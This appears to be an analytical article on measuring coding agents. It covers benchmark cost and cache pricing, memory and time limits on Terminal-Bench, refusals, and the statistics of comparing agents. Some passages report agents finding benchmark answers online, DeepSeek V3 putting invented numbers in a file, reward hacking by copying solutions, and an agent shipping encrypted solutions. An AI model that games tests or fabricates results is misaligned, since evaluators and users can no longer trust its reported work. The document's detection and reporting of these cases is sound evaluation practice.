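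ShellBench records safety failures separately from correctness failures. Of the 40,871 runs that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% failed a safety criterion, for example by exposing private information. These failures aren't equally harmful, and an agent can fail some criteria just by leaving out a detail.

In other logs, agents took shortcuts. On AssistantBench, a benchmark of research tasks on the open web, agents found the benchmark's answers online in eight cases, either in the dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper. On CORE-Bench, where agents must rerun the code behind published studies, DeepSeek V3 couldn't get a script to work and put invented numbers in a file. Some benchmarks now lower the score for such shortcuts.

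Harnesses can also fail silently and make a model look worse than it is. If a provider refuses a request because the user has sent too many, and the harness neither retries nor reports the error, the verifier records a wrong answer. Kapoor and colleagues changed several harnesses to prevent this, but obstacles such as a crashed browser or a missing software package still appeared in 40% to 56% of failed runs on the three benchmarks they checked for such problems. Many of those runs might have failed anyway. The amount of memory on the test machine can also affect results.

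A cost figure can hide similar faults. In imec's tests, one or two agents in Pi repeatedly got stuck, producing the same text until the system stopped them after four hours. Assuming a fix was coming, imec left the affected runs out of its Pi results. The GLM setup cost $18.16 an hour, so a sweep that waited four hours for a stuck agent would have cost at least $73, compared with the $45 imec reports.

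imec also noticed that one version of Claude Code had broken caching. Only 30% of input came from the cache, compared with 97% in a corrected version. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, the average price of input as a share of the list price is:

1 − 0.9 × cached share

This gives 73% for the faulty version and 12% for the corrected one. A customer paying by the token would have paid about six times as much for the faulty version, with the same input and the same answers.

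Reading the logs can also show that a low score has a mundane cause. In ShellBench's restaurant task, 828 of 846 runs chose the right venue, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because the agent hadn't named all the files that supported its choice. Those are real failures if the user needs the sources, and the request did ask for them.

The models that read the logs make mistakes too. People checked samples of Docent's flags on three benchmarks and confirmed 87% to 100% of them. Kapoor and colleagues didn't measure how many cases the tool missed, so the eight discovered answers are a minimum.

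All of this is still black-box measurement, because the logs contain only the model's inputs and outputs. A written chain of reasoning is also output, and it may not describe what produced the answer. In one AssistantBench run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the benchmark's answer on Hugging Face and then continued without using it. The log doesn't show whether seeing the answer influenced what the agent did next.

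## The Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index: how cost and time per task are calculated

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard overstated SWE-Agent's cost because it charged full price for cached input, and its researchers didn't trust their own time measurements. Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index gives each current coding agent one score for software work, and the company publishes the average cost and time per task from the same runs. These averages depend on rules about caching, crashes and refusals, and changing a rule can shift an average by more than the gap between two agents.

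### Three benchmarks and 966 runs

Version 2.1 of the index, which Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2026, combines three benchmarks with 322 tasks in total:

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent does | Score for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132 | Changes the code of a real open-source project | 0, or 70% to 100% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | Uses a command line for jobs in programming, science, security and system administration | Pass or fail, decided by tests |
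| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | Answers a question about how a codebase works | Pass only if a judge model accepts the answer on every criterion |

Each agent attempts every task three times, for a total of 966 runs. Artificial Analysis averages the three attempts at each task, then the tasks within each benchmark, then the three benchmarks with equal weight. Terminal-Bench has half as many tasks as FrontierCode, so each of its tasks counts twice as much. An agent that passes one more Terminal-Bench task in all three attempts gains half a point on the index (100 / 66 / 3).

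Each row in the index is one combination of model, harness and settings. Different settings get separate rows because they change the results so much. On its Intelligence Index, a broader test of models, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 11 times as many output tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest.

Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives these figures for 18 November:

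| Model and effort | Harness | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, xhigh | Antigravity CLI | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | Claude Code | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, xhigh | Claude Code | 58 | $15.47 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | Antigravity CLI | 55 | Not given |

One point is worth two Terminal-Bench tasks, so the first three agents are practically tied on score. But the most expensive costs more than twice as much as the cheapest. Google's and Anthropic's models each ran in their own company's harness, which may explain part of the difference.

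The cost per task also weights the three benchmarks equally, so it isn't the total bill divided by the number of tasks. Suppose an agent's runs cost an average of $20 in FrontierCode, $5 in Terminal-Bench and $2 in SWE-Atlas. The index's cost per task would be $9, but someone who ran all 322 tasks once would pay an average of $9.99 per task.

### The cost of one run

Providers charge different prices for four types of token, so the cost of a run is:

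cost = (N × new-input price + W × cache-writing price + R × cached-input price + O × output price) / 1,000,000

N is the number of new input tokens the provider doesn't cache, W the number it writes to the cache, R the number it reads from the cache, and O the number of output tokens. Prices are per million tokens. The cache hit rate is the share of input tokens read from the cache, R / (N + W + R).

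The table applies the formula to an invented coding run with 4 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. It uses the November prices for Claude Opus 5.5 listed in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026).

| Type of token | Price per million | Tokens at a 95% hit rate | Cost | Tokens at an 80% hit rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $4.00 | 20,000 | $0.08 | 20,000 | $0.08 |
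| Cache writing | $5.00 | 180,000 | $0.90 | 780,000 | $3.90 |
| Cached input | $0.20 | 3,800,000 | $0.76 | 3,200,000 | $0.64 |
| Output | $20.00 | 50,000 | $1.00 | 50,000 | $1.00 |
| Total | | 4,050,000 | $2.74 | 4,050,000 | $5.62 |

The agent reads and writes the same text in both runs, but the second costs twice as much. Each percentage point drop in the hit rate adds about 19 cents, because 40,000 tokens move from $0.20 per million to $5 per million.

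The hit rate matters this much because agents resend their history at every turn, so they take in far more tokens than they produce. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens for the model's full Intelligence Index test. At $40 per million, the output cost $11,000. A hit rate five percentage points lower would have added roughly as much to the total, even if the missed tokens were billed at the ordinary input price of $8 per million. Other providers have similar gaps between cached and ordinary input prices. GPT-6.2 Astra's cached input costs $0.40 per million tokens instead of $8, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

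The formula can also be used to check a vendor's claim about savings. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut most prices by 20% and the price of cached input by 60%, from $0.50 to $0.20, and that the company says the model also uses fewer tokens. At Opus 5's prices, the run with a 95% hit rate would have cost $4.38. The new prices alone therefore make it 37% cheaper, but the saving falls to 28% at an 80% hit rate.

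### Recorded tokens, typical caching

Since version 2.1, Artificial Analysis has taken token counts from the test runs and cache hit rates from separate, ongoing measurements of each model. The company prefers this typical rate to the one observed during the test.

Using a typical cache hit rate makes sense for comparing models, because the rate in a test depends partly on luck. A slow tool call can outlast the cache and make the next turn much more expensive. A provider might also have trouble with its cache on the day of a test. Using a typical rate keeps one bad day from inflating a model's published cost for months, and brings that cost closer to what a customer would pay now.

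But the harness also affects caching. A harness that changes its opening instructions during a run, or rewrites its history, loses cached text that another would keep. Suppose two agents use the same model and produce the token totals in the table, one with a hit rate of 95% and the other with 80%. Their real costs are $2.74 and $5.62. If the model's typical rate is 93%, the index's rule gives both a cost of $3.12, which hides the first agent's real advantage. The rule would also hide faults such as the broken caching that imec found in one version of Claude Code.

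The published cost is therefore calculated from measured token totals and an estimated split between cached and uncached input, so it may not match the invoice for a particular run. For some rows, the company instead reports the cost recorded during the run, either because it can't reconstruct the agent's token counts from the logs or because the model's price depends on the length of the prompt. Publishing each agent's recorded cache hit rate beside the typical one would let a buyer see whether a harness makes poor use of the cache.

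### API prices and what users pay

The index calculates cost from the provider's API token prices, although many people use coding agents through a monthly subscription. Subscribers pay nothing extra for another task until they reach their plan's limit, so the agent with the lowest API cost may not be the one that completes the most work within a plan. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarks de agentes de programación*, a Spanish version of the index page, also excludes infrastructure, engineering and supervision from its costs, so an agent that needs constant checking can cost more to use than the index shows.

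The cost figures also exclude temporary discounts. Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon at half price until the end of November 2026, but Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) uses the standard price throughout. On the Intelligence Index, Carbon cost $7.76 per task and the newer Gemini 4 Neon cost $6.44. With the discount, Carbon would have cost about $3.88, less than Neon, for anyone who had access to it that month. The standard price is still the better guide for a long contract.

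### Crashes, refusals and missing records

Runs that end in an error or exceed the time limit score zero. If the record for a run is missing, Artificial Analysis leaves that run out of the cost and time averages instead of counting its cost as zero.

Leaving out a run whose cost is missing can distort the average, as counting its cost as zero would. Suppose three attempts at a task cost $4, $5 and $15, and the $15 attempt crashed before its token counts were logged. The average cost should be $8, but the index would show $4.50. The score would still include the crashed attempt, so the score and the cost would cover different sets of runs. The bias is small if records go missing at random and larger if long or crashed runs lose them more often.

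Some Terminal-Bench tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, which models and providers often refuse to do. A refusal can affect a run in three ways:

| What happens | How the index treats it |
|---|---|
| The provider blocks the run | Artificial Analysis repeats it up to ten times, and it scores zero if every repeat is blocked too |
| The model itself refuses and the run ends | It scores zero, with no repeat |
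| The harness switches to another model, which finishes the run | It scores like any other run |

The repeats make blocking look rarer than it would be for a user. If a provider blocked a task 60% of the time, and each attempt were independent, the chance of eleven blocks in a row would be 0.6¹¹, or about 0.4%. The index's blocked rate for that task would be close to zero, even though most users' first attempts would be blocked.

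Because of the third case, a row named after one model can include work by another. This is why Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 with "Default Fallback" in its full name. A buyer would get the same substitution, so the row describes the product fairly, but it measures the model less exactly.

Artificial Analysis says a blocked rate of 2% means that refusals lower an agent's score by at most two points. That limit covers only blocked runs. A refusal can also lower the score without raising the blocked rate, because the substitute model is often weaker and may fail a task that the original model would have completed.

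### How long an agent works

The index reports time per task as wall-clock time. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, this covers reasoning, tool calls, work on files, shell commands and waiting for the model. The chart is labelled "active agent runtime", and the methodology separates the agent's own time from the full time of a task. The rest of the full time is presumably spent starting the test environment and grading the result.

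If the environment takes 2 minutes to start, the agent works for 10, and the tests run for 5, the agent time is 10 minutes and the full time is 17. Leaving out the grading makes sense, since a user doesn't wait for the benchmark's tests. Leaving out start-up is harder to justify, because someone using an agent in the cloud may have to wait for a fresh machine. These times are comparable with figures from another source only if both use the same definition.

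Time also depends heavily on the provider's servers. On the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon needed about 21 minutes per task and Carbon about 36, although Neon wrote 15% more output tokens. Neon produced about 110 tokens per second and Carbon 57. If writing took up all the time, Neon's time as a share of Carbon's would be:

1.15 × 57 / 110 ≈ 0.60

The recorded share was 21 / 36, or 0.58, so server speed accounts for nearly all of the difference. Server speed can change when a provider adds hardware or gains customers, even if the agent works exactly as before.

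Time limits make slow agents look faster than they are. A run that would need three hours but stops after two counts as only two hours in the average, and it scores zero.

### Runs that pass by cheating

After the benchmark scores a run, Artificial Analysis checks the run for reward hacking, such as copying a published solution, and changes the score to zero if it finds any.

On Terminal-Bench, a language-model agent checks every passing run for cheating by reading its full trajectory, the task and the tests. On FrontierCode, a program first scans the trajectories for known signs of cheating. Clear cases get a zero immediately, and a language model reviews doubtful runs that would otherwise pass. The agents being tested may still use the internet to install software or read documentation. On Terminal-Bench, searching for the solution doesn't count as cheating if the agent finds nothing and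 then works out the answer itself.

The reward hacking rate is:

runs that passed but then scored zero for cheating / all runs

The cheating rates for the two benchmarks aren't comparable, because each comes from a different detector with different rules. The opportunities to cheat also differ. Terminal-Bench's solutions are public, with copies on several sites. FrontierCode's tasks are secret, but they come from public projects where the real fix may be online. A higher rate on one benchmark could mean more cheating, easier cheating or a better detector.

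Even within one benchmark, the cheating rate depends on how often an agent passes. Suppose agent A passes 60% of its runs and cheats in 5% of those, while agent B passes 20% and cheats in 10% of those. A's rate is 3% of all runs and B's is 2%, although B's passing runs are twice as likely to involve cheating. Cheating as a share of passing runs would be more useful to a buyer who wants to know how far to trust a finished task.

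### Eight versions in seven months

A score of 59 on the index has no fixed meaning, because the tasks and the rules keep changing:

| Version | In use, 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May–June | First release, with SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Atlas-QnA |
| 1.1 | June–July | DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, replaces SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA |
| 1.2 | July | SWE-Atlas answers must meet every criterion to earn any credit |
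| 1.3 | July–August | Small changes to the same rule |
| 1.4 | August–September | Terminal-Bench 2.1; reward hacking scores zero; new rule for counting some reasoning tokens |
| 1.5 | September–October | Terminal-Bench 4.0, with harder tasks and new time limits |
| 2.0 | October–November | FrontierCode 1.1 replaces DeepSWE; new judge for SWE-Atlas |
| 2.1 | From November | FrontierCode 2.0; Terminal-Bench 4.1; typical cache hit rates in the cost |

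Changing the scoring rule can affect a score as much as changing the tasks. SWE-Atlas has 1,306 criteria for 124 tasks, or about 10.5 per task. If an agent had a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would score 95% with partial credit but only about 58% (0.95^10.5) if it had to meet every criterion in a task to get credit. Because SWE-Atlas makes up a third of the index, switching from the first rule to the second would lower the agent's index score by about 12 points.

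Version 2.1 lowered the published scores. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon 59. Three weeks later, their scores were 58 and 55. The harder version of FrontierCode probably explains most of the drop. In Cognition's own tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 9.1 points lower on FrontierCode 2.0 than on 1.1, which would lower its index score by three points.

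The November article doesn't give the version used for its scores. A reader who remembered Carbon's 59 from October and saw Neon's 59 in November would conclude that Google's new model was no better at coding, even though it was three or four points ahead on the same version.

Cost figures also need an index version and a date. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis released a new version of the Intelligence Index with new and upgraded benchmarks. The published cost per task at maximum effort was $2.34 for Claude Opus 5 on 1 September, before the change, and $10.04 for Claude Opus 5.5 on 28 October, after it. Because the two figures cover different tasks, the fourfold difference can't be used to check Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 is 40% cheaper.

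### When the cheaper model costs more

Many buyers compare only list prices. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often that leads to the wrong choice. They ran eight models on nine sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, science and programming, and compared all 28 pairs of models on each set. They defined a model's list price as the sum of its input and output prices per million tokens. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to run.

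Gemini 3 Flash had a list price of $3.50, compared with $15.75 for GPT-5.2, but the whole set of questions cost $643 with Gemini 3 Flash and $527 with GPT-5.2. The difference came mostly from thinking tokens, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which providers bill as output. On one lottery problem, both models found the correct answer, but GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749, so Gemini 3 Flash cost about 2.5 times as much despite its lower list price. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the costs without thinking tokens, the number of such reversals fell by 70%.

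The size of the reversal depends on the task, so no fixed correction to the list price would solve this. Gemini 3 Flash cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2 on one broad knowledge test, but about a quarter as much on a set of short factual questions.

Their largest reversal, a factor of 28, is less informative because it compares Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5, which doesn't seem to have used extended thinking in these tests. Moon (2026) points out in *The Price of Thinking* that Chen and colleagues also analysed cost separately from quality. A model that thinks less may give more wrong answers, so a buyer would want the cost per correct answer.

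The May 2026 revision of *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* covers 12 sets of tasks, including some for agents, and finds reversals in 32% of comparisons. According to Moon, it also attributes the reversals in agents' work to extra turns and longer histories.

There is a similar case in Artificial Analysis' figures, which the software company Arbisoft copied into its comparison *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* on 7 September 2026. Fable 5.1 cost $9.18 per coding task and GPT-6 Astra cost $4.72, although both had list prices of $10 for input and $50 for output, and Fable 5.1's cached input was cheaper, at $0.25 against $1. Fable 5.1 used 7.1 million tokens per task and GPT-6 Astra used 4.0 million. They ran in different harnesses and scored 70 and 67 respectively.

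A model with a higher list price can cost less per task than another model at some effort settings and more at others. Claude Fable 5.2 has twice the list price of Claude Opus 5.5 for input and output. Franzen reports that in Anthropic's own tests on FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 at high effort cost $6.72 per task, while Opus 5.5 at maximum effort cost $12.82 for nearly the same score. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did one setting below. In the November rows of the Coding Agent Index, Fable 5.2 at xhigh effort also cost more than Opus 5.5.

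Requesting a setting explicitly may change the cost, even when it matches the default. Moon ran 30 competition problems on Claude Sonnet 5, five times each with high effort requested and five times each with no effort setting. Anthropic's documentation gives high as the default, so the two requests should have been equivalent, but the explicit one cost 15% more per call ($0.080 against $0.070), with no detectable difference in accuracy. Moon always queued the explicit request first, so something other than the setting could have contributed. A buyer who wants to reproduce a published cost should still copy the exact request, including any settings it omits.

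## Terminal-Bench under different memory limits: the effect of the test machine

Two testers can send identical requests to the same model and get different completion rates, because the agent's tools run on a machine whose memory limit each tester chooses. An agent that installs software or runs a test suite needs memory for those programs. If the machine stops a program for exceeding the limit, the task may fail even though the model made no mistake.

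Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in Anthropic's test system. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is an earlier version of the command-line benchmark that now makes up a third of the Coding Agent Index. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported an experiment on how much the test machine affects scores.

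### Guaranteed allocation and kill threshold

Each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic ran the containers with Kubernetes, software that runs many containers across a group of machines.

Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers* describes two settings for each resource. The "request" is the amount the system reserves for the container, and the "limit" is the most the container may use. A container that reaches its processor limit only slows down, but if it exceeds its memory limit, the system may kill it.

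Anthropic had set both the memory request (the guaranteed amount) and the limit (the kill threshold) to the benchmark's recommendation. This is an easy mistake to make because Kubernetes copies the limit into the request if a tester enters only a limit. If the recommendation is 2 GB and a program needs 2.1 GB for one second, the system can kill the container even if the machine has plenty of free memory. With a 2 GB request and a 6 GB limit, the same run would continue. The official leaderboard used a service that lets containers temporarily exceed their allocation, which explains why its scores differed from Anthropic's.

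Coding agents often produce such spikes. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured Claude Code's memory use on 144 software tasks without memory limits. The agent's own software needed about 185 MB, and its tools used nearly all the rest, in bursts of one or two seconds. In the most extreme case, a task involving a medical-imaging library, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB. A limit near the average would have killed that run, while reserving enough for the peak would have left more than 90% of the memory idle on average. Agents also tend to rerun the same tests, and memory can build up each time, so a limit that is high enough for the first run may be too low for later ones.

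### Six settings for the same agent

Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness on the same tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no limits at all. These are the results for three of them:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommendation | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Up to three times the recommendation | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
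| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

The main effect of raising the memory limit, up to three times the recommended amount, was to prevent accidental crashes. The error rate fell by 3.7 points, but the success rate hardly changed. Anthropic's explanation is that most of the crashed runs were going to fail anyway, which it also saw in the run data.

The scores alone are weak evidence for that explanation. If half of the rescued runs had succeeded, the success rate would have risen by about 1.9 points (0.5 × 3.7), which is close to the spread of just under 2 points that Anthropic reports across this range. The p-value of 0.40 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 40% of the time, not that the true difference is zero.

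Raising memory above three times the recommendation also helped agents solve more tasks. Infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. The drop in infrastructure errors can explain at most 1.6 points of that gain, so the rest must come from runs that would otherwise have failed for other reasons. With more memory, agents could install large packages, start demanding programs and run heavy test suites.

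Some of those runs may have hit the memory limit without anyone counting it. According to Kubernetes, the system typically stops one process in the container, not necessarily all of them. An agent could then see a failed installation, switch to a worse approach and submit a wrong answer, which would look like an ordinary failure. The recommendations also cover processors, so if Anthropic relaxed both limits together, some agents may have succeeded because their programs finished sooner.

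### How a memory limit changes the test

The task bn-fit-modify requires a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing pandas, networkx and scikit-learn, which are Python packages for working with data. This works when the container has plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs much less memory.

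Suppose agent A always installs the packages, agent B always writes its own code, and both complete the task every time on a large machine. On a machine with too little memory for the packages, A's completion rate falls to 0% while B's stays at 100%. The task then tests whether an agent can fit the network in little memory, not just whether it can fit the network.

Both tests are useful. A developer with a powerful workstation may not care how much memory an agent needs for a few seconds, but a company that runs many agents on one server should. Zheng and colleagues calculate that 128 GB is enough for only 32 to 64 agents if each reserves the 2 to 4 GB it may need at its peak. Neither the developer nor the company can tell from a single score which test the agent took.

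Anthropic also varied the memory on SWE-bench, using 227 tasks with ten runs each. At five times the baseline memory, the success rate was 1.54 percentage points higher, or about 35 more successes in 2,270 runs. Scores rose with each increase in memory, but Anthropic gives no p-value for this result. A smaller effect than on Terminal-Bench is plausible because SWE-bench tasks need less memory.

### How latency turns into failure

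Time limits can have a larger effect than memory limits. Ignoring the time it takes to read the input, a run lasts about:

run time = output tokens / tokens per second + tool time

Suppose an agent writes 48,000 tokens, its tools take three minutes, and the task has a 15-minute limit. At 80 tokens per second, the run takes 13 minutes. At 60 tokens per second, it would take more than 16 minutes, so the harness stops it before it finishes. A slower provider can therefore turn a pass into a failure even when the agent makes the same decisions. Differences in speed can matter as much as the differences in tool calling among Kimi K2's providers.

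Model speed affects most of an agent's working time. In the runs by Zheng and colleagues, once the container had started, the model accounted for an average of 80% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 65% with GLM-4.7-Flash. A processor limit can also cause a timeout by slowing the tools.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of all failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the revised version from May 2026, ended in a timeout. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Gemini CLI, Google's harness.

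The next experiment allowed up to 32 times the standard time. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own simple harness. The longer limits closed most of that gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex's main advantage was therefore speed, which is still valuable to someone who needs the answer quickly. A buyer who saw only the standard scores would conclude instead that Codex made the model much more capable.

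A run that times out can still pass, because Terminal-Bench grades whatever the agent has left behind. Buchanan and colleagues graded timed-out runs and found that 11.8% passed. Harbor, the software that runs the benchmark, has a record of five attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 at a statistics task. Three timed out, but the average score was 0.60, so at least one timed-out run must have passed. Artificial Analysis scores every timeout as zero, so the same run could count as a success on Terminal-Bench's leaderboard and a failure in Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index.

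Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day. It suspects that its API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it hasn't measured the effect. If slow responses are the cause, companies that test their own models have an advantage, because they can reserve servers for the test while outside testers share the public service.

How testers treat infrastructure errors can also change the completion rate. Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of runs from their analysis of failures because of problems such as provider interruptions, login errors and crashed containers. Suppose 27 of 100 runs end this way and 50 succeed. The completion rate is 50% if the errors count as failures and 68% (50 / 73) if the tester removes those runs. Removing them gives a better estimate of the agent's ability if the errors are unrelated to what the agent does. But an agent can cause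 its own crash by using too much memory, and removing that run would hide a weakness.

### What later versions control

Terminal-Bench 2.1 raised resource limits only where they were clearly too low. Terminal-Bench (2026) lists eight tasks in which at least one valid approach couldn't finish reliably. According to Buchanan and colleagues, the general rule was to allow at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the verifier need. This makes the tasks possible, but an agent can still run out of memory if its approach needs more than the reference solution. The revision left bn-fit-modify unchanged. In the two tasks where only memory changed, pass rates rose from 15.0% to 18.3% and from 8.3% to 10.0%, so most of the failures there have other causes.

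Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, released in August 2026, went much further and gave every task a time limit of eight hours. The strongest models now rarely or never reach this limit, though Claude Sonnet 5, which used more than three times as many tokens as Claude Opus 5, still sometimes did. A slow provider therefore lengthens runs for most leading agents but no longer makes them fail. Version 4.1 keeps the same environments.

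The maintainers also recalibrated memory and processors with Anthropic's method, and Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's article, ran the experiments. The article had recommended a kill threshold at which scores stay close to those under strict limits, so that agents still have to use resources sparingly. Version 4.0 instead uses settings that don't reduce scores compared with a very large machine. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, three times the recommended resources would have met Anthropic's standard but failed the newer one, because removing the limits added almost 4 points.

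The newer standard suits a benchmark meant to measure ability. But both rely on finding no clear difference between two settings, and a tester can get that result by running too few tests, since almost any two settings look alike when the results are noisy enough.

These controls work only if testers keep the official settings. In 2025, OpenBlock Labs took first place on the leaderboard after giving its agent 30 minutes per task, although most tasks had a five-minute limit. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that the maintainers removed the score. The agent regained first place when the company resubmitted with the correct limits, but the extra time may still have raised its first score. According to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, the maintainers later removed the agent because its program contained encrypted solutions.

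Researchers can also disclose that they changed the limits and still make an unfair comparison. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with a limit of five hours per task. The comparison between the new harness and Claude Code is fair because both had the same limit, but the paper also compares the harness with official leaderboard results, which come from runs with the standard limits. Even the official memory settings don't guarantee equal conditions, because different container systems enforce them differently.

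### Should readers distrust gaps below 3 points?

Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until testers have documented and matched their setups. The 3-point threshold is a rule of thumb, and Anthropic's own figures would support either 3 or 4. Moderate changes in resources moved its Terminal-Bench scores by just under 2 points, and it estimates that ordinary sampling error adds another 1 to 2.

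One company's experiment can't establish a threshold for every benchmark. Anthropic doesn't name the Claude model in its main test or give the number of runs. The effect had the same direction in other Claude models but varied in size, and Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested models from other companies. Buchanan and colleagues cite a report by the Chinese company Z.ai that repairs to the test environment raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%, which gives some outside support for an effect of this size. But that result also comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the repairs included installing a missing program as well as preventing memory failures.

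A threshold of 3 points may be far too low for comparing scores from different testers. A longer time limit changed the gap between two harnesses by 25 points for GPT-5.4 mini, so a lead of 10 points means little if one tester allowed more time. When both agents run on the same machines with the same limits, much of the infrastructure effect cancels out because it helps or harms both. Some of it can remain, as with the two approaches to bn-fit-modify.

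Scores vary randomly between runs even when the setups match. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.8% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 61.8%, both in Claude Code. The gap is 3 points, or about two of the 66 tasks, which is just outside the range Anthropic warns about. But each score has a margin of about 3 points for variation between runs, so the order of the two models remains uncertain even on identical machines.

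## Comparing two agents: a worked example

Suppose a company tests two coding agents, A and B, on the same 100 tasks and runs each agent three times on every task. The agents and their numbers are invented. Both agents run on identical machines, every turn contains one tool call, and the harness stops any run after 60 turns.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 189 of 300 (63%) | 162 of 300 (54%) |
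| Failed tool calls | 892 of 8,922 (10%) | 447 of 8,940 (5%) |
| Turns per run | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Runs stopped at 60 turns | 0 | 48 |
| Mean time per run | 14.9 min | 15.3 min |
| Total cost | $270 | $180 |

The next table groups the tasks by their results. Within each row, an agent takes the same number of turns in every run. Real agents are never this regular, but the simplification makes the calculations easy to check.

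| Tasks | A's successes in 3 runs | B's successes in 3 runs | A's turns | B's turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 16 | 3 | 0 | 40 | 60 (stopped) |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 40 | 30 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 40 |

### Is A's lead real?

A leads by nine percentage points. The simplest test treats the 300 runs of each agent as independent. The standard error of a completion rate p over n runs, which is the typical size of its random error, is then:

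standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For A this gives 2.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 57.5% to 68.5%.

That interval is too narrow. A passed each task either three times or never, so its second and third runs added no information, and the company has 100 independent results for A instead of 300. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling repeated answers in this way. The remedy is to average the three runs of each task into one task score and use the spread of those scores:

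standard error = standard deviation of the task scores / √(number of tasks)

A's interval now runs from about 53% to 73% and B's from 45% to 63%. The overlap isn't enough to judge whether one agent is better, because both had the same tasks and tended to find the same ones easy. A paired comparison accounts for this by calculating the difference between the agents on each task and averaging the 100 differences.

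The company can get the interval for this average by resampling tasks:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the 100, allowing repeats, so that some tasks appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all six runs of every task drawn and calculate A's lead.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the leads.

| Method | Standard error of the lead | 95% interval for A's lead |
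|---|---|---|
| 300 runs per agent, treated as independent | 4.0 points | 1 to 17 points |
| 100 tasks, unpaired | 6.7 points | −4 to 22 points |
| 100 tasks, paired | 5.1 points | −1 to 19 points |

Only the faulty method gives an interval that excludes zero. Agent A is probably better, since B matches or beats it in only about 4% of the resampled sets, but the result doesn't meet the usual 95% standard.

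In *SkillJuror*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the same written instructions either as one long file or as a short file with links to others. The agent passed 189 of 410 runs with the linked files and 172 of 410 with the long file, a difference of 4.1 percentage points. The paper calls this gain "positive but modest", but its paired interval is ±6.0 points, so the data don't establish that there was a gain.

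### More tasks or more runs?

If the company added 50 tasks with the same pattern of results, the margin around A's lead would shrink from 10 points to about 8, and the interval would exclude zero. Unlimited further runs on the existing 100 tasks would shrink the margin only to 9.6 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks the company chose.

Real agents usually vary more between runs than A does. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that variation between runs typically adds more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of tasks does, so more runs can help a great deal. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, averaging each model's results over five successive training checkpoints raised the lead from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

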